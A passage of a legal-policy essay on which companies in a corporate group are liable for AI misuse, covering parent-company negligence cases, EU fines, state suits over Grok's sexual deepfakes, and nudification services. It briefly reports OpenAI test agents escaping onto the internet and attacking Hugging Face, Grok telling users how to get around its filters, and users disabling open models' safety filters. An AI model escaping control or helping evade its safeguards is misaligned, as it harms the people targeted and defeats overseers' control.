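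In *Vedanta Resources v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court considered a claim by people outside the group. Some 1,800 Zambian villagers said that a copper mine had polluted their water, and sued both the mining company and Vedanta, its parent in London. Lord Briggs held that the ordinary rules of negligence apply to parents, with no special test. Liability depended on how far the parent had taken over, supervised or advised on the relevant activity. A group-wide safety policy could make a parent liable if the policy was faulty, or if the parent trained the subsidiary's staff in it and enforced it. A parent could even be liable for claiming in published material to supervise its subsidiaries when it didn't.

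Two years later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Okpabi v. Royal Dutch Shell* (2021), a claim by about 42,500 people from the Niger Delta over oil spills. Lower courts had thrown out the claim against Shell's parent company. The Supreme Court reinstated it and warned against deciding such cases before the parent has disclosed its internal documents. Lord Hamblen added that legal control of the subsidiary is only a starting point, because a parent may control a company and leave it alone, or delegate so much that it controls very little. The issue is how far the parent shared in managing the activity that caused the harm.

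Both Supreme Court rulings decided only that the claims could go to trial. Vedanta later settled without admitting liability, so neither case shows how much supervision is enough. The villagers also complained of pollution from the subsidiary's own mine, whereas a fake nude reaches the victim through a user's wrongdoing, and English law seldom holds anyone liable for failing to stop a third party. The Shell litigation may help claimants on this point. In June 2025 a High Court judge ruled on preliminary questions of Nigerian law and accepted that Shell could in principle be sued over spills caused by thieves tapping its pipelines. An image model that users can easily turn to crime is somewhat like an unguarded pipeline, although a pipeline isn't sold as a tool for the public.

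American courts have a comparable rule for anyone who takes on a safety task to protect others and performs it carelessly. The American Law Institute's version covers only physical harm, which excludes most claims by people shown in fake nudes. *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007) might be more useful to them. Two mechanics had died in a refinery fire, and their families said the parent company had forced budget cuts that left the refinery short of training and maintenance. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent could be liable for a budget strategy it imposed through specific directions, in disregard of the subsidiary's interests and of foreseeable injuries, but not for setting a tight budget alone. By analogy, a parent that told its model company to halve its spending on filtering would probably not be liable, but it might be if it ordered the company to switch off the image filter before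 a product launch.

All these rules expose a parent to more risk of liability if it gets involved with its subsidiaries. The English version does the most to limit the advantage of staying uninvolved, because a parent can't safely advertise high standards of AI safety and then leave every subsidiary unsupervised. But a parent that makes no promises and gives no advice is still hard to hold liable.

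### BHP and the Mariana dam

In November 2025 the two companies that had headed the Anglo-Australian mining group BHP lost a full trial in England over the collapse of the Fundão dam near Mariana in Brazil. The collapse, ten years earlier, killed 19 people and sent mining waste down the Doce river to the sea. Samarco, which operated the dam, was a joint venture owned half by the Brazilian company Vale and half by a Brazilian subsidiary of BHP. More than 600,000 people, businesses and public bodies sued the two parent companies.

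Mrs Justice O'Farrell applied Brazilian law, which makes a "polluter" strictly liable for environmental damage and includes those indirectly responsible for the harmful activity. She held BHP liable as a polluter because of its role in controlling and financing Samarco. She also held it liable for fault under Brazil's civil code, finding that the risk of collapse was foreseeable and that continuing to raise the dam was negligent. She left the amount of compensation to a later trial. In January 2026 she refused BHP permission to appeal, which left it to ask the Court of Appeal directly.

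The judge applied Brazilian law, so her judgment doesn't extend the English rules from *Chandler* and *Vedanta*. Someone harmed by a fake image in England would normally sue under English law, which has no strict liability for "polluters" of this kind. The finding of fault is a more useful example for that claimant. BHP owned only half of Samarco, through another company, but the court still examined what people at the top had known and decided. A parent that shares ownership of a model company can't assume that a partner's equal stake will protect it.

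### One "undertaking" in EU law

European competition law applies to the *undertaking*, which is any unit engaged in economic activity and may consist of several companies. In *Akzo Nobel v. Commission* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that if a parent owns all of a subsidiary, regulators may presume that the parent decisively influences the subsidiary's conduct. The European Commission can then fine the parent for the subsidiary's cartel without showing that the parent knew of it. The parent can try to prove that the subsidiary decided its own conduct in the market, but few succeed.

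Victims can use the idea too. In *Sumal* (2021), a Spanish firm that had overpaid for trucks sued Daimler's Mercedes-Benz subsidiary in Spain over a cartel for which the Commission had fined Daimler. The Court allowed such claims only where the two companies belong to the same undertaking and the subsidiary's business is connected with the infringement, so a victim cannot sue just any company in a conglomerate.

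The AI Act uses the word "undertaking" mainly to set the size of fines. A company that engages in a practice the Act bans can be fined up to €35 million or, if it is an undertaking, up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose a model company has an annual turnover of €100 million and belongs to a group with a turnover of €50 billion. The maximum fine is €35 million if only the model company's turnover counts, but €3.5 billion if the whole group's does.

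The Act doesn't define "undertaking", but courts will probably give it the competition-law meaning. The Court of Justice gave it that meaning in EU data protection law in 2025, in a case about ILVA, a Danish furniture chain owned by a larger group. It held that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine. Using the group's turnover in this way doesn't make the parent pay. A regulator could base the fine on that turnover and still address it only to the subsidiary, which might not have the money. Developers of general-purpose models could also argue that only their own turnover counts, because Article 101 limits their fines to 3 percent of "their" turnover and doesn't mention undertakings.

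Musk's companies show why it matters which company a decision is addressed to. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over its blue ticks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. The Commission's announcement described the recipient only as X, which is little evidence of whether it would hold the rest of Musk's group responsible. Officials had reportedly considered counting the revenue of his other companies, including SpaceX, when setting the fine, on the ground that he personally controlled X. Counting SpaceX's revenue would be easier to justify today because SpaceX now owns X.

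Victims receive none of the money from these fines. A large fine gives a parent company a reason to supervise the subsidiary that develops the model, but a person shown in a fake image must still find a company that owes her damages.

### Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX

On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia filed separate suits over sexual images that people had made with Grok. They are the first American states to sue over the issue, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Oregon sued the rocket company, Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX), according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). It also sued X Corp. and two companies named SpaceX Super Intelligence, which carry on xAI's business under its second new name this year. Virginia also sued SpaceX, X and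 the AI subsidiary, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

Virginia and Oregon both rely on consumer protection statutes. They say the companies told the public that Grok was safe while promoting a "spicy mode" that could turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image. Oregon also alleges that the companies failed to disclose Grok's known defects and used unconscionable sales tactics (Johnson, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon hit SpaceX with fresh lawsuits over Grok-created CSAM*). Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). The states have an easier task than a private victim, who would have to show that SpaceX owed her a duty of care, but they would still normally have to connect SpaceX with the deception.

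Accounts differ on what SpaceX did. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said in his department's press release, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), that SpaceX had "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards". The release also calls X and Grok SpaceX products. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) says the states allege that executives at a subsidiary made the decision and that Musk led it, which leaves the parent's part less clear. The most specific allegation about SpaceX's own conduct may be Virginia's claim that SpaceX and its subsidiaries promoted Grok for its "rebellious streak". Johnson also reports an allegation that SpaceX and Musk repeatedly failed to block the feature after it became clear that people were using it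 illegally.

Timing is SpaceX's best defence. The estimate of three million sexualised images covers 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, but SpaceX did not announce that it was buying xAI until 2 February, according to City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026). SpaceX can say that it neither owned nor ran Grok when most of the known harm occurred. Buying a company's shares also does not by itself make the buyer liable for what the company did earlier, and xAI kept its debts when it became a subsidiary.

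According to The Record, the states allege that Grok can still produce sexual images of people without their consent and gives users instructions for getting around its filters. If so, some of the alleged violations happened while SpaceX was the parent. Stanciuc adds that the company warned investors in an October securities filing that Virginia was considering a suit. The warning suggests that the company's leaders knew about the dispute by then, but not that they were making decisions about Grok's filters.

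Musk was chief executive of both SpaceX and xAI when Grok's images spread, which makes the parent's role harder to separate from xAI's. Under the presumption from *Bestfoods*, a court would begin by assuming that he acted for xAI in decisions about Grok. That is quite believable for decisions made before February, when SpaceX didn't yet own the chatbot and had little to gain from its popularity. For later decisions, the states could argue that he was also serving SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June and reached a value of more than $2 trillion (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). They would need evidence of particular decisions, such as an instruction to keep a feature because it would attract users before the share sale.

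Oregon also cites audience figures from SpaceX's filings. By the end of March 2026, about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features, out of roughly 550 million on Grok and X together. Under *Vedanta*, a parent's published statements can help make it responsible, but these figures show only that SpaceX reported the business as part of its own. A statement that SpaceX's managers tested and approved Grok's safeguards would be much stronger evidence.

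A spokesperson for the AI subsidiary responded for the company, telling Silverman that people who tried to make such images had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards. The subsidiary said it had promptly tightened its protections, now uses software to screen every prompt and output, and notifies the police. It didn't address whether SpaceX should answer for Grok. Oregon disputes the value of the company's reports. According to the state, xAI sent the American clearing house for child exploitation more than 135,000 reports from 2025 on, but investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the others lacked necessary information.

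Baltimore had sued SpaceX in March alongside X Corp. and two xAI companies, and its complaint shows how little a plaintiff may be able to allege against a new parent. The city describes in some detail how xAI developed Grok and X distributed it, each through its part in "the x.AI corporate enterprise". It introduces SpaceX with only the company's founding, Musk's influence over it and the announced purchase of xAI. The city also gives separate reasons why Maryland's courts have jurisdiction over xAI and X Corp., but covers SpaceX only in general statements about all the defendants. SpaceX could argue that it isn't liable for images from January because it didn't join the enterprise until February.

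Nobody has suggested that the AI subsidiary is an empty shell, so the states may not need SpaceX's money. Both are asking for court orders against the alleged practices, and they may want SpaceX as a defendant because an order that binds the parent makes it harder for the group to continue those practices through another company. SpaceX may also hold documents that show who made the decisions.

### California's suit against OpenAI's foundation and company

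A week earlier, on 16 November, California had sued OpenAI (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). This case concerns a developer losing control of its own models rather than misuse by a customer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, for about two and a half days. California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

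The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. California calls both "OpenAI" and alleges throughout its introduction that "OpenAI" ran the tests, ignored the warnings and misled the public. Grouping them is convenient at the start of a case, when the state can't yet know who decided what. But it doesn't prove that the foundation took part, and a judge could later require the state to distinguish between the two.

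After a reorganisation in October 2025, the foundation held only about a quarter of the company's shares but kept the right to appoint the directors, so a rule based on share ownership would understate its power. It also has a safety committee that can demand precautions and stop the release of a model, an arrangement California's attorney general helped to secure. Under *Vedanta*, that committee would be one of the first things a court examined, because it gives the parent a direct part in safety. The foundation could itself be at fault if the committee reviewed the tests and let them continue, but it might escape liability if the committee never learned of them, even though the committee existed to oversee safety. It would be odd for California to give a parent with no safety committee more protection than one that had created a committee at the state's urging.

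Other states have chosen their defendants differently. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida therefore did not have to guess which of them had made each decision, but it must now deal with five sets of objections. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* over Character.AI names the app maker and its two founders but not Google, which had never bought the app maker and so was not its parent company.

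### Buying a company, or only its model and staff

When two companies merge, the one that survives takes over the liabilities of both. If a buyer purchases only assets, such as a model and the computers that run it, it normally leaves the seller's liabilities behind. American courts make four traditional exceptions. The buyer is liable if:

- it agreed, expressly or by implication, to take on the liabilities
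- the sale was a merger in all but name
- the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller
- the parties arranged the sale to escape liability by fraud

California added another exception in *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977). Herbert Ray fell from a defective ladder whose maker had sold its factory, name and customer list, then dissolved. The buyer kept making the same ladders under the same name. The California Supreme Court held the buyer liable because the sale had destroyed Ray's chance of compensation from the original maker, the buyer could spread the cost as the maker would have, and it benefited from the maker's reputation. Most states have rejected this *product-line* exception. A California victim could rely on it if a group bought an image app, dissolved the seller and kept running the app under its old name.

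In some recent AI deals, the larger company has hired the smaller one's staff and licensed its technology without buying its shares or the whole business. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection kept its name and continued with a new chief executive. Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI was similar.

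These deals probably avoid successor liability in most cases. Courts looking for a disguised merger usually ask whether the seller's owners became owners of the buyer, whether the seller soon closed down, and whether its managers and operations moved to the buyer. In a licensing deal, the people move, but the seller survives and its investors typically receive cash instead of shares in the buyer. The licence is often non-exclusive, so the seller still owns its model. *Ray* is also a poor fit unless the buyer takes over the same app and the deal leaves the seller unable to pay.

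A victim may have a better chance of recovering money from the seller's shareholders. If most of the payment goes straight to them and leaves the seller unable to pay its debts, creditors may be able to recover some of it under fraudulent transfer law or the rules on dividends. But that claim is only against those who received the money, so the buyer, which now employs the model's makers, keeps the benefit of the deal. The buyer is still liable for anything it did itself, before or after the deal. If it puts the licensed model into a new product, it is liable for that product like any other app maker.

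Competition regulators have been more willing to look past the form of these deals. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, amounted to a merger that it could review, though it then cleared the deal. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to cartel damages in *Skanska* (2019). Finnish companies had bought asphalt businesses, dissolved the companies that had belonged to a cartel and carried on the work. The Court held the buyers liable to a city that had overpaid, since otherwise companies could escape liability by reorganising. If American courts adopted this reasoning, a buyer that took a model, the people who made it and its customers would find it harder to avoid liability to the model's victims. Applying the same rule to a buyer that only hired a few engineers would be less fair, because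 a new employer has no obvious reason to pay for harm caused by a former employer's product.

### Making shareholders pay in proportion

The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a much simpler rule in a 1991 article, *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. If a company couldn't pay the people it had injured, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall, in proportion to their stake in the company. The injured people would not need to prove fraud, control or carelessness by a shareholder. Lenders and other creditors who had chosen to deal with the company could still collect only from its assets.

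Suppose a victim wins $1 million against a model company that has $50,000. A parent owns 80 percent of the company, and an outside investor owns the other 20 percent. The parent would owe $760,000 of the $950,000 shortfall, and the investor would owe $190,000. Neither would owe more if the other couldn't pay.

Proportional liability answers the objection that shareholders would have to worry about one another's wealth, because someone who owns a thousandth of the company owes at most a thousandth of the shortfall, whoever owns the rest. Hansmann and Kraakman expected share prices to fall when a company took uninsured risks, which would give its managers a reason to avoid them. To stop shareholders from escaping liability by selling their shares at the last moment, they proposed holding liable those who owned shares when victims sued, when managers learned that suits were very likely, or when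 the company dissolved, whichever came first.

Joseph Grundfest, a law professor and former member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made the main reply in 1992. He argued that shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors whom victims couldn't reach, such as foreign funds or companies with few assets. Those investors would pay more for the shares because they wouldn't expect to pay the damages. Share prices would then hardly reflect the risk, and victims would still go unpaid. Hansmann and Kraakman answered that such trading would be expensive and that lawmakers could block much of it.

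Grundfest's reply is strong for a company with thousands of shareholders around the world but weaker for a subsidiary with one parent, because the victim would know whom to pursue and a parent that runs a business in the same country usually has assets there. A legislature could therefore apply the proportional rule only to corporate shareholders, or only to those that own more than half of a company, without affecting ordinary investors. The main fairness objection is that the parent would pay even if it had supervised the model company well. But it would pay only after the model company's own money and insurance had run out, so it could reduce its exposure by leaving enough of both in the company. It could also sell the model company to a foreign owner with no assets in the victim's country, though a legislature could make that harder by keeping the former parent liable for models released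 before the sale.

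## Which company can prevent misuse at the lowest cost

The competing views rest partly on different beliefs about who can stop misuse cheaply. Justice Gorsuch assumed that the maker of the finished product usually could, while supporters of group liability assume that a parent company could make its subsidiary do so. Safeguards take engineers' time and have other drawbacks. A filter also blocks some lawful requests, monitoring exposes private ones, and a delayed launch loses sales. A safeguard prevents less misuse if people can easily switch to a tool without it.

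Nearly all the evidence concerns sexual images, so it may not apply to fraud or voice cloning. The best-documented case is Grok's image tool.

### How many sexualised images Grok made

In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit any posted picture with Grok in one click. On 31 December he shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after it. Two campaign groups also analysed samples: AI Forensics in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

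| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, from around the turn of the year | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 of 4.6 million, from 29 December to 8 January | Realistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or 3 million in eleven days |

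All three used AI models to classify the images and checked some of the results by hand. The shares differ largely because their definitions differ. Under the Center's definition, an ordinary beach photograph would count as sexualised. Its researchers did not look at users' requests or the original pictures, so they could not tell how many people had consented, and the three million figure is not an estimate of unlawful images. The Center's figure of about 23,000 images of children is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

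The sudden rise suggests that the product's design and publicity mattered as well as the model's abilities. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that anyone who wanted to make and spread a fake nude used to have to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and post it elsewhere. On X, a single public reply to a woman's photograph could do all of this. xAI owned X, whereas a developer selling its model to an outside app might not have known that the app worked this way.

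### What changed after the restrictions

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later X said it would stop Grok's public account from putting real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's own app or website.

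Nine Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot in private, using clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They told it that the people shown had not consented, and sometimes that the pictures would be used to humiliate them. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every prompt when given the same or nearly identical ones. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the test did not show how Grok would have handled those requests. In a separate test, The Verge found that Grok would still undress men, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026).

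Fontana and colleagues measured what was left on X between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok and could analyse 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these. One researcher reviewed the flagged conversations and confirmed that 1,526, or about 3 percent of those analysed, contained explicit requests for intimate images that Grok had fulfilled. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

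That 3 percent and the Center's 65 percent measure different things, because the Center counted any realistic picture of someone in swimwear, regardless of who requested it or why. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether this kind of abuse became more or less common. The fall in the number of images is better evidence that the restrictions worked, at least on Grok's public account.

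In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported that dozens of the hundreds of public links its journalists reviewed on Grok's website led to sexualised images or videos, some made without consent. The material disappeared after WIRED contacted the companies. By October, Grok was refusing to remove a woman's dress in a test by the *Guardian*, but it offered a "less explicit version" that might show her in underwear, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026).

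### Refusals by the model developer

When a request is plainly abusive and the developer hosts the model, the developer is probably the cheapest cost avoider, because a single change to the model applies to every app that uses it. The Reuters test suggests that three of xAI's competitors already had a workable safeguard.

Someone still has to decide what the model should refuse. In the *Guardian* test, ChatGPT and Grok both removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove her dress. A later ChatGPT response acknowledged that exposing a woman's hair can violate her privacy or religious practice. The woman was AI-generated, so the test harmed nobody, but it showed that a filter designed around bare skin misses some humiliating edits. A broader filter can block harmless images. Techdirt's Mike Masnick points out that Minnesota's ban on nudification tools counts the inner thigh as an intimate part,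 so a cautious developer might block images of a runner in shorts.

Many abusive requests are also hard to recognise one at a time. About three quarters of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed combined at least two kinds of change. A user might ask Grok to open two shirt buttons, then shorten the skirt, then make the fabric wet. Some users attached one photograph of a person and another of a costume, so their text contained little sign of abuse. A filter that looks for words such as "undress" would miss many of these requests. The developer needs to check the original photograph, the whole conversation and the finished image together. Checking all three takes more computing power, but a company that hosts the model for its own chatbot has access to them.

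The study also gives a rough idea of how often such a filter would be wrong. The researcher rejected 1,117 of the 2,643 conversations that the AI model had flagged. If xAI had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have wrongly refused about one image conversation in 45 while stopping most of the abuse. A filter built for the purpose should do better, because the researchers chose a model that flagged too much and had a person correct it. Even at that rate, wrongful refusals seem a small problem for a tool people use mostly for fun, though they would be a much bigger one for a clinic that edits pictures of patients before surgery.

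### Monitoring users and handling complaints

A company that runs the accounts can also stop repeat offenders. In the same study, 839 users made the 1,526 confirmed images. The 170 users who made more than one accounted for 56 percent of the images, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. If X had suspended each of the 170 after their first image, it would have prevented about 45 percent of the total, provided they didn't open new accounts. Suspensions might have prevented even more, because the researchers saw only some of Grok's conversations and probably missed other repeat offenders. Suspending these users also would not have affected lawful users.

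When another company's app uses a developer's model, the developer may not know which customer sent a request. The app maker can then act at lower cost, unless it shares what it knows with the developer. It can do this without revealing names. OpenAI, for instance, lets apps attach a scrambled user code to each request so that OpenAI can spot repeat offenders. A developer could require such a code for access at little cost to either company.

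The app maker can also check for consent, which no model can detect from a photograph. An app that edits only the customer's own picture could require a live selfie and compare it with the uploaded photograph. This would inconvenience customers and require the app to handle sensitive data about their faces. It would also stop people from editing group photographs, so it makes more sense for a swimwear try-on app than for a general photo editor.

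Monitoring also reduces privacy, since the company must examine requests that people thought were private. xAI has promised Canada's privacy commissioner that it will look for problematic content without waiting for complaints, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Automated checks that delete their records quickly would intrude less than employees reading conversations, but they would leave less evidence for victims and the police.

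Handling complaints costs less than constant monitoring, but complaints come after the image exists and help only if the company acts on them. In a 2024 audit of X described by Fontana and colleagues, researchers reported some intimate images as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright infringements. X removed none of the first group within three weeks, but quickly removed the second, so it evidently had the staff or software to act promptly. Online services face heavy liability under American law if they ignore copyright complaints, so the difference probably reflects legal incentives more than cost.

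Lawmakers have since tried to close that gap. Since May 2026 the American Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. In September the British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), told technology firms that they must soon have safeguards against the spread of intimate deepfakes and other illegal intimate images. Platforms can compare new uploads with digital fingerprints of images that victims have reported. This is cheap and makes few mistakes, but it can't detect an image that nobody has reported yet.

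### A parent's power over launch dates

A parent company rarely sees individual requests, but it can ask what the tests showed, pay for more of them and postpone a launch. Finding the problem with Grok would have cost very little, since nine journalists with no special access exposed it with 98 prompts. Any group that can pay to train a large image model has the money to run the same test before releasing it.

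Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that the tool was launched "without proper safeguards or sufficient consideration of potential privacy harms" (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) and that both xAI and X Corp. had broken Canadian privacy law. He recommended that they suspend the tool until adequate safeguards were ready, which he thought would give them a reason to fix it quickly. The commissioner has no power to compel them, and Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that they refused.

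By then SpaceX owned both companies and could have ordered the pause. It had some idea of the stakes, because its filing for the share sale put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). At the original launch, before SpaceX bought it, xAI was X's parent and controlled both the image model and the site where the model's pictures appeared.

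A pause costs more than a filter because it takes the tool away from everyone. It could also have reduced X's valuable traffic. Conger and colleagues report that in early January, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. A parent is the cheapest cost avoider when a subsidiary's managers are rewarded for growth and someone above them needs to say no. A parent adds little if the subsidiary already tests its products properly.

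### Who keeps nudification services running

Some companies sell this misuse and so have no wish to prevent it. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 nudification services, built on open-source models, that let people without technical skills undress someone in an uploaded photograph within minutes. Fontana and colleagues summarise two other studies of how such services work and make money. One found that many of 20 popular websites target women. The other found that the features, advertising and prices of 29 apps encouraged people to make images without consent.

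The maker of a nudification app could prevent the harm at almost no cost to anyone else by not selling it. Since it won't, the next companies to consider are its suppliers. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, checked which outside services 85 nudification websites used. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Payment firms could also limit these sites, since a site that can't take cards loses many of its customers. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* names Visa and Mastercard as companies that let such services make money.

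The audit is good evidence that a few large firms supply many of these sites. It does not show that the firms knew what the sites did, or that the sites would have closed without them. A hosting company normally can't see what an app's users request, and a login service sees even less. But both can read a home page that offers to undress any woman. Refusing to serve such a site takes little work and has almost no effect on lawful customers, so these suppliers are cheap cost avoiders once someone alerts them to it.

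Cutting off one supplier sometimes works. MrDeepFakes, a deepfake pornography site with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a critical service provider ended its contract and the site lost its data. But users can move elsewhere. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), cited by Fontana and colleagues, found that a new American law had not suppressed activity on three forums where people made such images. Researchers who studied the anonymous message board 4chan found that people there shared links to special-purpose sites and to general tools such as Grok and Meta AI, and delivered the results through ordinary file-sharing services. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, note that some of the links looked like advertising for the sites. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes a similar network on 4chan and Reddit, in which forums, model hosts and file-sharing companies support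 people who make the images or sell the tools.

App stores have more power over a phone app than a web host has over a site, because most people install apps from only two stores, and those stores review each app before listing it. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding 55 apps that could digitally undress people in photos in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Apple removed 28 of them after hearing about the findings, which suggests that its review had missed them or let them through. Reviewers can easily catch an app that advertises undressing, but they will have more trouble with one presented as a clothing design tool. Stricter rules would also delay or exclude some legitimate photo-editing apps, and app stores have no control over websites.

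### Models that anyone can download

The case for making a model's developer responsible is weaker once the developer has published the model's weights, because it can no longer see requests, suspend abusive users or take the model back. Users can also remove the safeguards. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, anyone able to edit a line or two of code could switch off the filter that blocked explicit pictures.

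Retraining makes this easier still. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict particular real people, nearly all of them women. People had downloaded them about 15 million times. Someone can make such a variant at home from as few as 20 photographs. The developer of the original model plays no part in the retraining and would probably never know about it.

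The developer's best opportunity to prevent misuse therefore comes before release, when it chooses the training data. If it removes sexual images, as Stability AI said it did for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, users who want to generate them must retrain the model. Skilled users can do so, but the extra work would deter some teenagers who only want to embarrass a classmate. The removal also affects lawful users, because a model trained on few images of unclothed bodies draws anatomy badly. Nobody seems to have measured how much abuse this filtering prevents. It might prevent little, because one person can post a retrained copy online for everyone else to use.

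After a model is released, the websites that host retrained versions are the best placed to prevent misuse, because they can read a version's description, see sample pictures and remove the file. In May 2025 Civitai, one of the largest of these sites, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Users soon moved thousands of them to Hugging Face, another hosting site. Payment companies can therefore have a lot of influence over a hosting site, but one site can achieve little alone. Such a ban would work better if several large sites enforced it together.

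For downloadable models, no single company can prevent misuse at the lowest cost at every stage. The developer can reduce the danger only before release. After that, whoever retrains the model, hosts the retrained copy or sells an app built on it is better placed to prevent misuse.

### ClothOff and an app maker nobody can find

In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the operator of ClothOff, a nudification service. She alleged that a classmate had used it to turn an Instagram photograph, taken when she was 14, into a fake nude. Her lawyers, who include members of a Yale Law School clinic, want a court to order the operator to delete its images and shut the service down. The operator is a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the lawyers believe a brother and sister in Belarus run it. In January 2026 the lawyers were still trying to serve the defendants with court papers.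 The two main app stores had removed ClothOff by then, but people could still use it on the web and through the messaging service Telegram.

If the operator never appears, the court may enter a default judgment against it. But the teenager can collect damages only if she finds assets in a country that will enforce the judgment, so making only the app maker liable would leave her with little. It would also hardly deter ClothOff's anonymous owners if they expect never to pay damages, and they can set up another company if this one gets into trouble.

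Public authorities have had more success acting against websites than private victims have had against the sites' owners. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification sites in 2024. About a year later, ten sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. In June 2026 the U.S. Justice Department seized the domain names of sites that had published fake nudes of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). A seizure can take away a site's address even if its owners are overseas, but it doesn't compensate victims, and the owners may reopen under a new name.

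Victims have to look for another company that a court can reach, but none of ClothOff's likely suppliers is like a developer that hosts its own model and sees every request. A login provider may never have examined the site, and a payment firm may know it only as a photo editor. If the service uses a modified open model, the original developer may have had no contact with it for years. Each could truthfully say that another company was better placed to stop the misuse. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this the "many hands" problem and argues that, for AI agents, requiring providers to disclose information does not solve it.

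A duty that begins when a supplier receives specific evidence is a better fit, because suppliers would not have to search millions of customers for another service like ClothOff. A victim, a police force or another company could send the same evidence to the host, the login service and the payment firm. California's AB 621 works much like this and gives suppliers 30 days to cut off a deepfake pornography service. That is a long time when a site can make fake nude images of someone in minutes, and a login provider or payment firm could act much sooner.

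## How liability rules change each company's reasons to invest in safety

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent misuse only if it expects to pay the damages itself. A company that could prevent misuse cheaply may still decide not to, because a court could collect very little from it or because its contracts pass the damages to someone else. Companies can also respond to a liability rule by changing their prices. Economists study these responses with simplified mathematical models of a market. These models can't predict what a real company will spend on safety, but they help show when a liability rule would work.

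### When the user cannot pay

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) examines when a manufacturer should pay for harm its customers do to others. Its main example is guns. The manufacturer can add safety features, the customer can take more care, and the harm may be accidental or deliberate.

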